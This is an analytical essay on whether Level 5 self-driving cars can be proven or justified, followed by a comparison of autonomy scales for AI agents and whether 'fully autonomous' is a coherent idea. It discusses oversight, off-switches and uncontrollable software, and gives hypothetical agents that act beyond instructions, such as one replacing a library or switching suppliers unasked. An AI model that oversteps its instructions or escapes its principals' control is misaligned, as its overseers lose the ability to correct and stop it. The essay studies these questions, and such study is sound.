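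Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who thought RAND's conclusion was right but pointed out that the calculation depends on the system staying the same and on people using it in the same way, including the same environment and pattern of driving. Ladkin (2025), in a post with the same title in that discussion, was disappointed that the report ignored two aerospace papers from almost 25 years earlier. Ladkin also quotes Phil Koopman, another safety researcher, who called the report dated because people have since explored many more limits to such calculations.

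Miles driven in one environment may be weak evidence of safety in another. If packed snow made up 1% of American driving (an invented figure), a fair sample of 275 million miles would include 2.75 million on snow. If nobody died on those, the rule of three would put the death rate on snow below about 109 per 100 million miles, which is a hundred times the average human rate. A car ten times as deadly on snow as the average human driver is overall would still have about a three in four chance of driving those miles without killing anyone. Waymo's miles in Phoenix include no packed snow, so they provide even less evidence about driving on it.

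California's November 2026 ban on Waymo's freeway rides, which called the cars an "imminent hazard", is a real example. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the state intervened after repeated incidents in construction zones, and that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. An incident needn't be a crash, but 271 million miles of evidence about other streets had not shown how the cars would behave around cones and lane shifts at freeway speed.

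Strigini's other assumption, that the system stays the same, is hard to meet for a company that keeps improving its software. Waymo's total grew by about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace, one unchanged version of the software would need around 16 months to cover 275 million miles, and few companies would leave known faults unfixed for that long. Miles driven before an update still provide some evidence, since most of the system usually stays the same, but engineers who know what changed have to judge how much, because the formula doesn't account for updates.

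Level 5 also requires a car to complete its trips, so deaths aren't the only thing to count. A car that pulled over at every minor obstacle would kill hardly anyone but would be nowhere near Level 5. Abandoned trips are much easier to measure than deaths because they happen more often. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet abandons fewer than one trip in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 trips in a row without an abandoned one. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California in September. At that rate, Waymo could run the test in less than a day, though the result would apply only to the kinds of trips it already offers.

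### Situations nobody has recorded yet

Even inside its own area, a fleet keeps encountering new kinds of situations. Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good developed a way to estimate how often this happens. The chance that the next trip brings a new kind of situation is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of trips so far.

Suppose a company has logged 1,000,000 trips and sorted every odd event in them into kinds, such as a sofa in the road or a horse at a traffic light. If 400 kinds turned up only once, the estimated chance that the next trip will involve a new kind is 400 divided by 1,000,000, or 0.04%. In a fleet that makes 500,000 trips a week, about 200 of them would involve something new.

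The kinds seen only once matter because they help estimate the chance that the next trip will contain something new. If we remove one trip from the log at random, it contains something found in none of the others only if it includes one of the 400 kinds seen once. If each of those kinds was on a different trip, the chance of picking one of those trips is 400 in a million. The chance that the next trip contains something new is about the same, because it too will be compared with a long list of other trips.

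More driving lowers the rate, but perhaps not by much. Suppose that after 10 million trips the log has 2,000 kinds of situation that have occurred only once. The chance of meeting a new kind on any given trip has halved, to 0.02%. If the fleet has meanwhile grown tenfold, it now meets about 1,000 new kinds a week instead of 200, so the company's staff have five times as many to deal with even though they are rarer per trip.

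The estimate has two weaknesses. It depends on how finely the company sorts events, such as whether it counts a brown horse and a white horse as different kinds, and it covers only trips like those already in the log. In the Wall Street Journal discussion, Bayen described a car trained on plenty of dogs and cats but not on sheep or cows, and asked, "Would we let the car drive in rural France?" The company could not answer that by counting one-off events in San Francisco.

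A new situation isn't necessarily a failure, either. A car can stop for Rajkumar's kangaroo without recognising it. If the fleet in the example handled 99 of every 100 surprises sensibly, only two of the 200 a week would be failures. So engineers don't have to foresee every situation to reach Level 5, which would be hopeless, but they do need a car that usually does something reasonable in the situations they missed. They would still have to prove that it usually does, and every surprise so far came from roads the fleet already served.

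### No complete test, at any level

In section 8.2 of the 2021 edition, SAE International states that "it is not possible to describe or specify a complete test" that would conclusively verify a feature's level. Instead, the manufacturer assigns the level by design intent, usually drawing on what it knows about the feature's design, development and testing. A prototype robotaxi with a test driver on board is therefore already Level 4 if its makers are designing a Level 4 vehicle. The core of the section was the same in 2018. In a note next to that edition's flow chart for assigning levels, SAE International adds that the information needed to answer the chart's questions "cannot be empirically derived".

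The lack of a complete test doesn't mean that nobody could ever show a car to be Level 5. Section 8.2 is about every level, and thousands of Level 4 cars are carrying passengers without such a test, so if the lack of one ruled out Level 5, it would rule out those cars too.

A Level 5 claim is also harder to prove than a Level 4 claim. A company that builds a Level 4 car can shrink the operational design domain until the evidence covers it. If it hasn't tested enough in snow, it can keep the cars off the road when it snows. The maker of a Level 5 car can't restrict the domain this way, so its claim always covers places and conditions that nobody has tested.

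We let people drive in conditions they haven't been tested in. A teenager in Florida can take a short driving test on a dry street and get a licence that is valid in Alaska in January, though nobody has shown that the teenager can drive there. We accept this partly because we know a lot about how people behave on unfamiliar roads, where most slow down and some turn back. A machine may fail in ways we don't expect, so we learn less from a short test of a machine.

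A company could start to fill the gap by testing in randomly chosen places. The rule of three applies to towns as well as miles. If a car coped with 300 randomly chosen American towns without preparation, the company could be 95% confident that the car would cope with at least 99% of American towns. That would be a lot of work, but feasible, and because the sample is random, the result would also apply to towns the car hadn't visited. The test would provide little evidence about rare weather unless the company went back in winter, and the car might still fail in as many as one town in a hundred. Even so, the test would be far better evidence about Level 5 than another 300 million miles in the same few cities. I don't know of a company that has published anything like it.

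Regulators don't wait for certainty. Kalra and Paddock suggested supplementing road mileage with simulation and scenario tests, along with rules designed from the start to change as evidence comes in. They expected some uncertainty to remain even then. The first global technical regulation on automated driving won formal approval in June 2026, according to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026), so governments think they can set terms for automated cars. "Nobody could ever prove it" is true of Level 5 if proof means certainty. It is probably false if proof means the kind of evidence on which regulators already let cars drive themselves, though nobody has that evidence for Level 5 yet.

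### Who would pay for the last roads?

Finally, "never" can mean that companies could build Level 5 but won't bother. Krafcik's remark that it is "not even necessary" fits this meaning, as does Bayen's remark that the outcome will depend on the market.

The argument is about falling returns. A robotaxi company starts where many people want rides and the driving is easy. Each later extension tends to add harder roads and fewer passengers. Imagine that preparing an area and keeping it in service costs $5 million a year, wherever it is. In a city that takes five million rides a year, that adds a dollar to each ride. In a mountain county with 20,000 rides, it adds $250. (These numbers are invented too, and a small county would surely cost less than a city, but the cost would have to fall more than a hundredfold to make up the difference.)

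Empty driving makes this worse. Hubbard found in state data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, even though the state's robotaxis work in some of the busiest places in the country. Where houses are miles apart, a car would probably drive even further between fares. Juergen Reers of Accenture told Ziegler in 2023 that he thought sensors, maps and computers would make a Level 4 vehicle too expensive for one owner, so it would have to run as a shared shuttle, ideally around the clock, to earn back its cost. Prices have fallen since, but a vehicle that has to stay in use all day still needs to work where there are many passengers.

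Governments could make the roads easier to drive instead, with traffic lights and signs that transmit their status to cars. Rajkumar said such a signal can reach a car from several hundred metres away, far beyond the range of its cameras. This has the same cost problem, because each junction needs its own equipment and the last junctions to get it would have the least traffic.

There are two good replies to this argument. The first is that it assumes each new area costs money to prepare. If Tesla could open most roads with a software update, as it hopes, the last county would cost little more than the first, and most of the argument from falling returns would no longer hold.

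The other reply is that the last few driving conditions are worth much more to people who can't drive than to the average customer. A car that handles 98% of trips is a great convenience for someone who can drive the other 2%, but someone who is blind or has epilepsy can't make those remaining trips. The value of the car may therefore jump at the very end of the scale, where the returns were supposed to have dwindled to nothing. This is also why SAE International keeps Level 5 separate from Level 4.

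The people with the strongest claim to driverless cars are those who can't drive and live outside the areas that robotaxis serve. They are few and scattered, and many of them aren't rich, so taxi companies will tend not to serve them without subsidies. Cars that could serve them might still be worth building. Governments have paid to bring post and electricity to farms that no private company would have served at the same price, and they could do the same for driverless cars.

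A blind woman in a rural county mostly needs a car that can take her to the shops, the doctor and her friends. A Level 4 service that covered her county's roads in ordinary weather would do nearly all of that, and would cost much less than a car that can drive anywhere in the country. So her case is mainly an argument for extending Level 4 to places where it isn't profitable, rather than for building Level 5. Level 4 would not cover the morning when it has snowed, her neighbours are driving to work as usual, and she has a dialysis appointment. A human driver could cover those few mornings, and for a long time that will probably be cheaper than building Level 5, provided that somebody in the county still drives for a living.

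## What "fully autonomous" means on scales for AI agents

A car has one job, so the SAE committee could define full automation by keeping that job fixed and removing the limits on where a system can do it. An AI agent can have many different jobs, such as booking flights and repairing databases, so each person who writes levels for agents has had to decide what "fully" applies to. Most of their scales end in "full autonomy" or something close to it, but the scales differ on what an agent at that level can do and what the people around it can no longer do.

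### Five readings

"Fully autonomous" has at least five meanings on these scales:

- *Unattended*: no user takes part between the start of a task and its end.
- *Uncontrollable*: nobody can oversee the agent, which means watching it, correcting it and stopping it.
- *All-task*: the agent can do every task.
- *All-condition*: the agent can do its work, whatever that is, in every condition.
- *Goal-setting*: the agent chooses its own goals instead of taking them from a principal, the person or organisation for whom it acts.

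An agent can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. A dishwasher runs unattended for two hours, but anyone can stop it by opening the door. A program that nobody could stop might still depend on its user for a password. Oversight can also be partial. A user might be able to watch an agent through its log and stop it by cutting its power, but not correct its plans.

Researchers who study how people work with machines complained about this confusion long before language models. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013), a response to a US Defense Science Board report on autonomy in military systems, distinguishes two everyday senses of "autonomy". *Self-sufficiency* is the ability to take care of oneself, as when a person can live independently. *Self-directedness* is freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region.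 Neither guarantees the other. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more on their own than NASA let them do. A large team of engineers micromanaged them because the consequences of a mistake would have been too serious. The opposite error is to leave a machine unsupervised on a job it can't do.

The all-task and all-condition readings are about self-sufficiency, and the uncontrollable reading is about self-directedness. The unattended reading involves both, since an agent may be left alone because it needs no help or because nobody has thought to check on it. Goal-setting is harder to classify. Bradshaw and colleagues link it to self-sufficiency, but that seems wrong, because a machine could set its own goals and be unable to achieve any of them.

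"Unattended" is especially easy to confuse with "uncontrollable". Shneiderman (2020), who argues for a human-centred approach to AI, holds that more automation doesn't have to mean less human control. He measures the two separately and recommends designs that score high on both.

### Five cases

Suppose a script copies a folder of photographs to a second disk at two o'clock every morning, and its owner hasn't touched it since writing it four years ago. The script is fully autonomous if that means running unattended, but it isn't autonomous at all under the other readings, because the owner can easily delete it, it does only one thing, it fails if the disk is full, and it doesn't choose its own goals.

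The script meets an official definition of "fully autonomous". *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) reports that in 2005 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applied the term to any system that should be able to carry out its mission without human intervention, provided the mission stays "within a defined scope". The script's mission is copying and its scope is one folder. NIST also graded autonomy by how complex the mission is and how difficult the surroundings are, so the script would presumably get a low grade despite being fully autonomous. Without some measure of difficulty, a program can count as fully autonomous just because its task is simple.

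Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe an AI agent much like a backup script. Its only tool is a calculator, and it works through large volumes of sums in the background without supervision. They rate its autonomy as potentially high and its agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, as low.

One common measurement has the same weakness. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers define and test agents, list the human intervention rate among their safety metrics. Let *h* be 1 for a run in which a supervisor had to step in and 0 for any other run. Over *N* runs, the rate is

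(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*.

A coding agent that needed help on 3 out of 200 nights has a rate of 1.5%. The backup script has a rate of zero after about 1,460 nights, but its rate would also be zero if the disk had been full since March and nobody had checked.

An off-switch provides real control only if somebody is likely to use it before the damage is done. Suppose a programmer gives a coding agent a project with forty failing tests, runs it in a sandbox (a sealed-off copy of a computer with no connection to the outside), and goes to bed. For eight hours the agent writes code, runs it and tries again. It is unattended but not uncontrollable, because she has an off-switch. If the agent deleted the project at three in the morning, though, she would be asleep and the switch would make no difference. The sandbox would still protect her, because she could throw the copy away.

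During the night the agent also replaced an outdated software library without being told to. This was a choice of means, since its goal was to pass the tests. The scale of goal complexity in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) makes roughly this distinction between choosing means and choosing goals. An agent at the second-highest level breaks a difficult goal into many subgoals and balances them, while only an agent at the highest level generates its own goals without limit.

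A robotaxi's passenger can sleep through the trip, so nobody in the car takes part in the driving. A remote assistant sometimes helps, and whether the car is then still unattended depends on whether the assistant counts as a user. The company keeps control, since it can take its cars off the road at any time. The car does one kind of task, in limited conditions, and the passenger chooses the destination. A Level 5 version would differ only in the conditions it could drive in.

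A personal agent with access to a bank account is harder to classify. Suppose its owner tells it to keep the house supplied, pay the bills and spend no more than $2,000 a month. It orders food, renews the insurance and one day switches the household to a cheaper electricity supplier. It is unattended on most days. The owner can stop further payments by cutting off its access to the account, but that doesn't bring back money already spent. It does many tasks, though far from all. It is less clear whether it sets its own goals. The owner never mentioned electricity suppliers, but saving money on bills is arguably part of paying them. The broader the instruction, the more an agent's choice of means looks like a choice of ends, and there may be no sharp line between them.

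Three published scales, each running from 0 to 5, place similar AI agents at very different levels. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents that send email, run commands on a computer and manage files. It puts them at level 2 of the scale in Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) because they could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026) proposes a scale for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body he heads. On that scale, an agent that can approve expenses of up to $1,000 but must refer larger ones to a person is at level 3. *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), on artificial general intelligence, gives the autonomous personal assistant as its example of level 5.

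Finally, people can lose control of a program that has no general ability. An example would be a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, whose author cannot recall it. Technicians can clean the machines they know about, but some copies always survive elsewhere, so the worm as a whole is uncontrollable. It is also unattended. Yet it does only one thing, works only on computers with a particular unrepaired flaw, and has a goal its author fixed in advance.

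### The last level of each scale

The oldest of the main scales comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how an operator controls an underwater vehicle and its mechanical arms from a distance, with varying amounts of help from a computer. The scale has ten levels. At level 10, the computer does the whole job if it decides the job should be done, and tells the human only if it decides the human should be told. This is unattended operation, and it weakens oversight because people can't correct something they don't know about. It also involves a little goal-setting, since the computer decides whether to act at all. But people chose the job, and ordinary software already works this way. A phone can check for a security update at night, install it and display a notice only if it needs to restart.

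Later readers often treated the ten levels as a plan of development, with each step harder than the last. In a passage that Bradshaw and colleagues quote, the Defense Science Board called this a misreading. A mission involves many functions at once, and people and computers can share each one differently. An underwater vehicle could keep its depth without notifying anyone while its arm moved only with the operator's approval, so the vehicle would have no single level.

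Morris and colleagues call their last level "AI as an Agent" and describe it as "fully autonomous AI". They say it can act in line with human aims without *continuous* oversight and knows when to consult humans. It is therefore unattended most of the time but still controllable, and an agent that never asked for advice wouldn't meet the definition. The AI doesn't have to be able to do every task, but they expected this level to become practical only with AI that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults over a wide range of tasks.

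In 2023 they marked personal assistants of this kind as "not yet unlocked". Assistants that act through a user's accounts are now ordinary products, so in that sense their example now exists. But the agents in *Agents of Chaos* did not know when to consult people, and if they are typical, that ability has been slower to arrive.

Feng and colleagues define their five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An agent at the observer level doesn't need user involvement and has "no means for" it. When it meets an obstacle, it keeps trying until it finds a way past. The user can read its activity logs and press an emergency off-switch but can't redirect it. Their example is an agent that turns a single request into a finished report on the economic impact of generative AI, with data analysis and charts. Agents can already do this, and a developer could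 put one at the observer level by removing every user control except the off-switch.

On this scale, a "user" is whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI. An agent at the lowest level, where the user is an operator in charge at every step, might therefore be closely supervised without any human involved.

They also sketch a test, but it measures how much help an agent needs, while their definition is about how much help its designers let it receive. An evaluator runs the agent without help on a set of tasks, and if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold on all the main ones, the agent is at level 5. If not, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until the agent succeeds often enough. An agent that completes 85% of each kind of task alone is at level 5 if the threshold is 80%, but at a lower level if it is 90%. An agent could also pass even if its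 user could redirect it through a chat window, which the definition of the observer level rules out.

At least one later restatement of the five levels omits the off-switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses the levels to sort a company's agents by risk, and at level 5 the user can only monitor the agent. It puts every level 5 agent in the highest of three risk tiers. If the calculator agent ran with no user involvement, it would apparently be in the same tier as an agent with full authority to make payments. The framework also has a separate autonomy score, which is only medium where a human can intervene. An off-switch allows intervention, so an agent at the original observer level could get a medium autonomy score but a high rating for its level, and the high rating would decide its tier.

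At Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's last level, A.5, the system is "able to perform all tasks without oversight or control". They treat this as a loss of the principal's control, so A.5 includes the uncontrollable reading. It also drops A.4's restriction to "certain circumstances", which suggests the all-condition reading. It is less clear whether A.5 includes the all-task reading. They grade generality on a separate scale, whose last level covers every human cognitive task, so the two scales would partly repeat each other if A.5 also covered every such task. "All tasks" probably means all the tasks in an agent's own line of work, but they don't say so.

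It is also unclear where an agent's task begins. They rate AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, at only A.3, partly because people have to start and end its games, but they rate a Waymo car at A.4 even though a passenger has to order it. The SAE standard avoids this problem for cars by excluding the decision to make a trip from the dynamic driving task, but nobody has drawn that boundary for agents in general.

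*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes its last level in two ways. In its table of levels, the model in a fully autonomous agent "creates & executes new code", and the sample line of code starts from a user's request. Any coding agent does that, so by this definition fully autonomous agents are common. The text instead describes systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", which a sandbox is meant to prevent. By that definition, they exist only where somebody runs a coding agent without restrictions or where the restrictions fail. The paper's case against fully autonomous agents rests on this second description, which comes closer to reading "fully autonomous" as uncontrollable.

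Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents*, grade agents that manage, prepare and analyse an organisation's data. Their level 4 agent needs no supervision or explicit instructions. It monitors the organisation's systems and finds and deals with problems by itself, so it is unattended and does some goal-setting. At level 5 it must also invent methods instead of applying known ones. Inventiveness isn't autonomy in any of the five senses, since even a chemist with a very strict boss can be inventive.

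The order of the levels is also doubtful, because it puts invention at level 5, after independence at level 4. Luo and colleagues place the most advanced research systems just short of level 3, yet in some fields AI systems have already found new algorithms, often with people supervising them, before reaching the independence of level 4.

Mirsky defines the last level as "full autonomy in all conditions". Mirsky's example is a digital agronomist, an AI system that decides what a farm plants, waters and harvests, and revises its long-term strategy without needing human oversight. It has no human instructions or constraints to override. It can set intermediate goals, but it keeps what Mirsky calls a persistent mission, and it would count as disobedient only if it rejected that mission as a whole. The agronomist only farms, so even a scale whose last level covers "all conditions" doesn't require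 an agent to perform all tasks.

Two more scales define their top level differently. A level 5 agent on Reavis's scale can set goals and perhaps modify its own behaviour, but humans keep "strategic oversight". Reavis includes the level for completeness and doesn't think any business should deploy such an agent yet. The OECD has a four-step scale, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce. At the third step, the system acts on its own unless a human stops it, and at the fourth it acts without human involvement. The short descriptions don't make clear whether this means that nobody is watching or that nobody is able to intervene.

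| Scale | Last level | Readings used | Does an existing system meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | The computer determines whether to do the job and whether to inform anyone | Unattended; partly uncontrollable; a little goal-setting | Yes, in narrow jobs such as automatic updates |
| Morris and colleagues | "Fully autonomous AI" that knows when to consult humans | Unattended | In part: the assistants exist, but their judgement about when to ask is unreliable |
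| Feng and colleagues | The user can only read logs or switch the agent off | Unattended; partly uncontrollable | Yes, if the developer removes the other controls |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | "All tasks without oversight or control" | Unattended; uncontrollable; all-condition; perhaps all-task | Only if "all tasks" can mean a few simple ones |
| Mitchell and colleagues | "Creates & executes new code", or does so "beyond predefined constraints" | Unattended; uncontrollable in the text only | Yes by the table; by the text, only without working restrictions |
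| Luo and colleagues | Invents new methods, with no human needed | Unattended; some goal-setting; also invention | No, though AI has invented methods under supervision |
| Mirsky | "Full autonomy in all conditions" | Unattended; uncontrollable; all-condition; some goal-setting | Not as described |
| Reavis | Sets goals, with only strategic oversight | Unattended; goal-setting | Not for safe business use, in his view |
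| OECD, in Lassiter and Bent | Acts without human involvement | Unattended; perhaps uncontrollable | Yes, if it means only that nobody takes part |

On all nine scales, "fully autonomous" means that the agent runs unattended, a standard that a backup script meets. None of them clearly requires an agent that can do every task, although that is probably what most people imagine "full autonomy" to mean, and such an agent may not be a coherent idea. The scales differ most in how much control people keep at the highest level. People remain in charge of strategy on Reavis's scale, have an off-switch on Feng and colleagues' scale, and have no control on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale.

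Lassiter and Bent, citing a 2025 source, state that fully autonomous agents "are not yet in operation". They note that the scales measure different things, such as the agent's performance or the user's role, but don't specify what they mean by "fully autonomous". Their statement is true if the term means able to do every task, but false if it means running unattended, and would have been false in that sense in 1978. If the term means uncontrollable, the statement is mostly true, with exceptions such as the worm.

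### From "all conditions" to "all tasks"

Some of the confusion comes from borrowing the SAE scale for something other than driving. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, Luo and colleagues, Reavis and Mirsky all took driving levels as a model. The change is easiest to see in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who summarize SAE's Level 5 in a footnote close to their own A.5. By their summary, a Level 5 vehicle performs all driving functions under all conditions with no driver needed. They summarize the standard fairly, but confusion arises when they adapt it to AI agents.

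Scales for AI agents change Level 5's "all driving functions" to "all tasks". Driving has a limited set of functions, such as steering, braking, signalling and watching the traffic, so a car can perform all of them. The set of tasks for a general agent has no clear end, so nobody could write a complete list.

Mirsky's scale replaces "no driver needed" with "without oversight or control". A driver does the work, while an overseer watches it and can correct or stop it, so a company can do without drivers and still employ overseers. On the SAE scale, Level 4 already needs no driver, and Level 5 removes only the limits on where and when the car can drive. Mirsky's level 4 example is a warehouse robot that works inside a fence and takes orders from supervisors who can override it. Level 5 removes both the fence and the override.

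The two scales can rank the same two machines in opposite orders. A car that could drive on every ordinary road in the country, with staff monitoring it and able to call it back, would be at SAE Level 5 but no higher than A.4. An airport shuttle on an enclosed track is only at SAE Level 4. But if nobody monitored or controlled the shuttle, it would fit A.5 better than the car, provided that "all tasks" means all of the shuttle's tasks.

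SAE's "all conditions" covers only those a typically skilled human driver could handle. The four borrowed autonomy scales also drop this human benchmark, without naming another. Morris and colleagues do compare AI with skilled adults, but on their performance scale, not their autonomy scale. Without a benchmark, the definition makes no allowance for an agent that stops at a problem no human could solve either.

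A definition closer to SAE's Level 5 would start with a particular job, such as bookkeeping for small firms. The agent would have to do that job in every situation a typically skilled bookkeeper could manage, including when a client brings in a box of unsorted, damaged receipts at tax time. The firm's owner could still inspect the books, give instructions and dismiss the agent.

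## Whether an agent that can do everything unaided is a coherent idea

A bookkeeping agent has a definite job and a human to measure it against. Many people who talk about full autonomy have something larger in mind: an agent that can do any task, in any conditions, with no human needed. Perhaps nobody will ever build one. A more basic doubt is whether those words describe anything that somebody could build. As an argument, the doubt runs like this:

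1. The last level of a scale has to name a definite state, which an agent either has or hasn't reached.
2. "All tasks in all conditions" names a definite state only if something fixes which tasks and conditions count.
3. In driving, a closed task and a reference human fix them.
4. General work has neither a closed task nor a reference human.
5. So "all tasks in all conditions" names no definite state for a general agent.

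### Do the premises hold?

Premise 1 doesn't require a sharp boundary, since Level 5 is a definite level even though its boundaries are imprecise. The premise does rule out using "fully autonomous" only to describe the direction of progress, as companies sometimes use such terms. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a press report of the GPT-6 Astra launch in September 2026, where OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called artificial general intelligence (AGI) a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", then welcomed the reporters to the AGI era. Premise 1 stands because a level, unlike a mission, needs an end point.

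Premise 2 also holds, but it requires less than it seems to. A rule can define a set without a list. Nobody could write down every even number, for example, but anyone can tell whether a given number is even. Morris and colleagues accept that nobody can list all the tasks of a general intelligence, and they propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding. The lack of a list alone doesn't make the idea incoherent, since nobody has listed every road condition either, but general work does need a rule for deciding whether any proposed task counts.

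One such rule is to count every task that anyone could describe. This rule is definite, so premise 2 does not rule out the literal reading of "all tasks". But no possible agent could do all of those tasks, as an example with two buttons shows.

Premise 3 holds, except in borderline cases, because one person does the whole job of driving. "What a typical driver could manage" therefore covers both the task and the conditions.

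Premise 4 is the weak one. The list of tasks is open-ended, but we can still choose a reference human to decide which tasks count. Suppose a task counts if a skilled professional could do it remotely with a computer, a phone and the usual software. Filing a company's accounts and finding the fault in a payroll system would count, but rewiring a house and predicting next week's lottery numbers would not. This rule also has borderline cases, but it classifies most tasks immediately.

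People have made claims of this kind for a long time. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, recall that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of "any work that a man can do". Machines were nowhere near that by 1980, and people understood the prediction well enough to see that it was false, so it must have had a definite meaning.

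"Unaided" also has to be defined relative to a human professional. A bookkeeper phones the client about a missing receipt, and a lawyer needs instructions before settling a case. Some tasks consist of involving another person, such as getting a patient's consent to surgery. Taken literally, "all tasks" and "no human needed" therefore contradict each other. They are consistent if "unaided" means with no more help than a human professional would need for the same task.

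So premise 4 is true only of the phrase as people usually use it, without specifying a human. The argument therefore supports only a weaker conclusion, that "all tasks in all conditions" doesn't describe a definite state until somebody specifies whose tasks they are. Several definitions of AGI try to specify this.

### Which human?

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify whether "humans" means average workers, the best ones or whole teams. It also measures work by its economic value, which changes over time.

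Suppose an economy has only two kinds of work, bookkeeping and nursing, and customers pay $50 billion a year for each. An AI system takes over all the bookkeeping, so it does half of the economically valuable work. Competition then cuts the price of bookkeeping by 90%, to $5 billion. The system does the same work as before, but its share is now $5 billion out of $55 billion, or about 9%. A system could therefore come close to doing "most" of the work and then lose share because its success lowered prices. Using one year's prices throughout would fix this, but the charter doesn't specify a year.

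Morris and colleagues also object that some things that take intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price, and that a system legally barred from a job would create no value there even if it could do the job well. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) mentions a cruder test that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, based on whether an AI could generate $100 billion in profit. This test is definite, but it doesn't measure generality, since the iPhone has earned billions too. The company now puts less weight on the term AGI, judging by heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), a report on the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April.

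Morris and colleagues compare an AI system with adults who have the relevant skill. A system that translates Portuguese, for example, is compared with people who can translate Portuguese. To be a "Competent AGI", a system has to reach the 50th percentile of such skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. The higher levels require reaching the 90th percentile, then the 99th, and finally outperforming everyone. The comparison group changes with the task, so the scale works even though no one person does every job.

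It also means that no real person matches the reference human in every skill. Suppose that 1% of adults have each of several specialised skills, and that having one skill doesn't make a person more likely to have another. Half of the people with a skill are at or above the median for it, so 0.5% of all adults qualify in any one skill. The share who qualify in four is 0.005⁴, or about four people among six billion adults. Probably nobody qualifies in five. Real skills overlap more than this, but someone who matches the median translator, tax adviser, radiologist, structural engineer and patent lawyer is still a composite of several people. A composite can be a good benchmark, just as a school can describe a pupil who is in the top half of the class in every subject even if it has no such pupil.

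Morris and colleagues also hesitate to put a number on "most". They expect it to be very high but probably below 100%, because people count as generally intelligent without being consistent across all tasks. Another question they leave open is whether the humans in the comparison may use AI tools. If a tax adviser may consult the agent being tested, she can usually at least match it by copying its answer, so the agent might never clearly outperform her, however good it became.

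"Levels of AGI" suggests that a system at its highest performance level, superhuman, might do things no person can, such as communicate with animals. A percentile can't measure such an ability because there are no skilled humans to rank.

Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to measuring AI against a single reference human. They define an AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". They divide a standard psychological model of human abilities into ten parts, such as reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, and give each part 10% of the score. OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57% in total and 0% for storing long-term memories.

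The definition deliberately excludes physical skills, specialised know-how and the "superhuman aggregate" of all educated people. A system that scored 100% would therefore resemble an exceptionally able recruit on the first day of a job, ready to learn accountancy but not yet an accountant. It might not be an agent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims that AGI has arrived, points out that the definition doesn't specify whether performance on request is enough. If it is, a system could score 100% by answering one question at a time.

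Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. This is much closer to what most people mean by an agent that can do everything, but the definition still doesn't require the system to do every task.

A fourth proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), sets a lower standard. It recommends comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, and giving both the same instructions and tools.

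| Definition | Reference human | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans", not specified | Work without a price, and up to half of the rest |
| Morris and colleagues | Adults with the relevant skill, task by task | Physical tasks, and an unstated share of cognitive ones |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | One well-educated adult | Physical tasks and specialised job know-how |
| *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* | A sample of adults with secondary schooling | Whatever takes a specialist |

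Jobs also change. Nobody was a web designer in 1985, and an agent that could do every job of that year would be of limited use now. A definition can name a date, though its last level will then become outdated. It can also include a test of the ability to learn new skills, which Morris and colleagues consider essential to generality. Human performance can set the standard for this too. If a skilled worker can retrain in six months, an agent at the last level should take no longer.

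Finally, some tasks are beyond any one person, such as designing an airliner, and some are beyond everyone, such as forecasting the weather on a given afternoon ten years ahead. A definition of a fully autonomous agent can include the first kind by counting what teams can do, but it has to exclude the second, just as SAE allows a Level 5 car to stop in a white-out. An agent that met this definition could do everything that people can do, but many other tasks could still be beyond it.

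### Two buttons

"Everything" can also be taken literally, without any human standard. An agent might then have to press one of two buttons. In world A, pressing the left button first brings a reward every day forever, and pressing the right button first brings none, ever. In world B, the effects are reversed. The agent can't observe anything beforehand that would tell it which world it is in.

Let *p* be the chance that the agent presses left first. Its expected share of the full reward is *p* in world A and 1 − *p* in world B. The two shares add up to 1, so no agent can earn the full reward in both worlds. An agent that always presses left gets everything in A and nothing in B, and one that tosses a coin gets half on average in each. A faster computer would not help, because the agent has no information about which world it is in. To earn the full reward in both, it would need a clue before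 the first press or a second chance after it.

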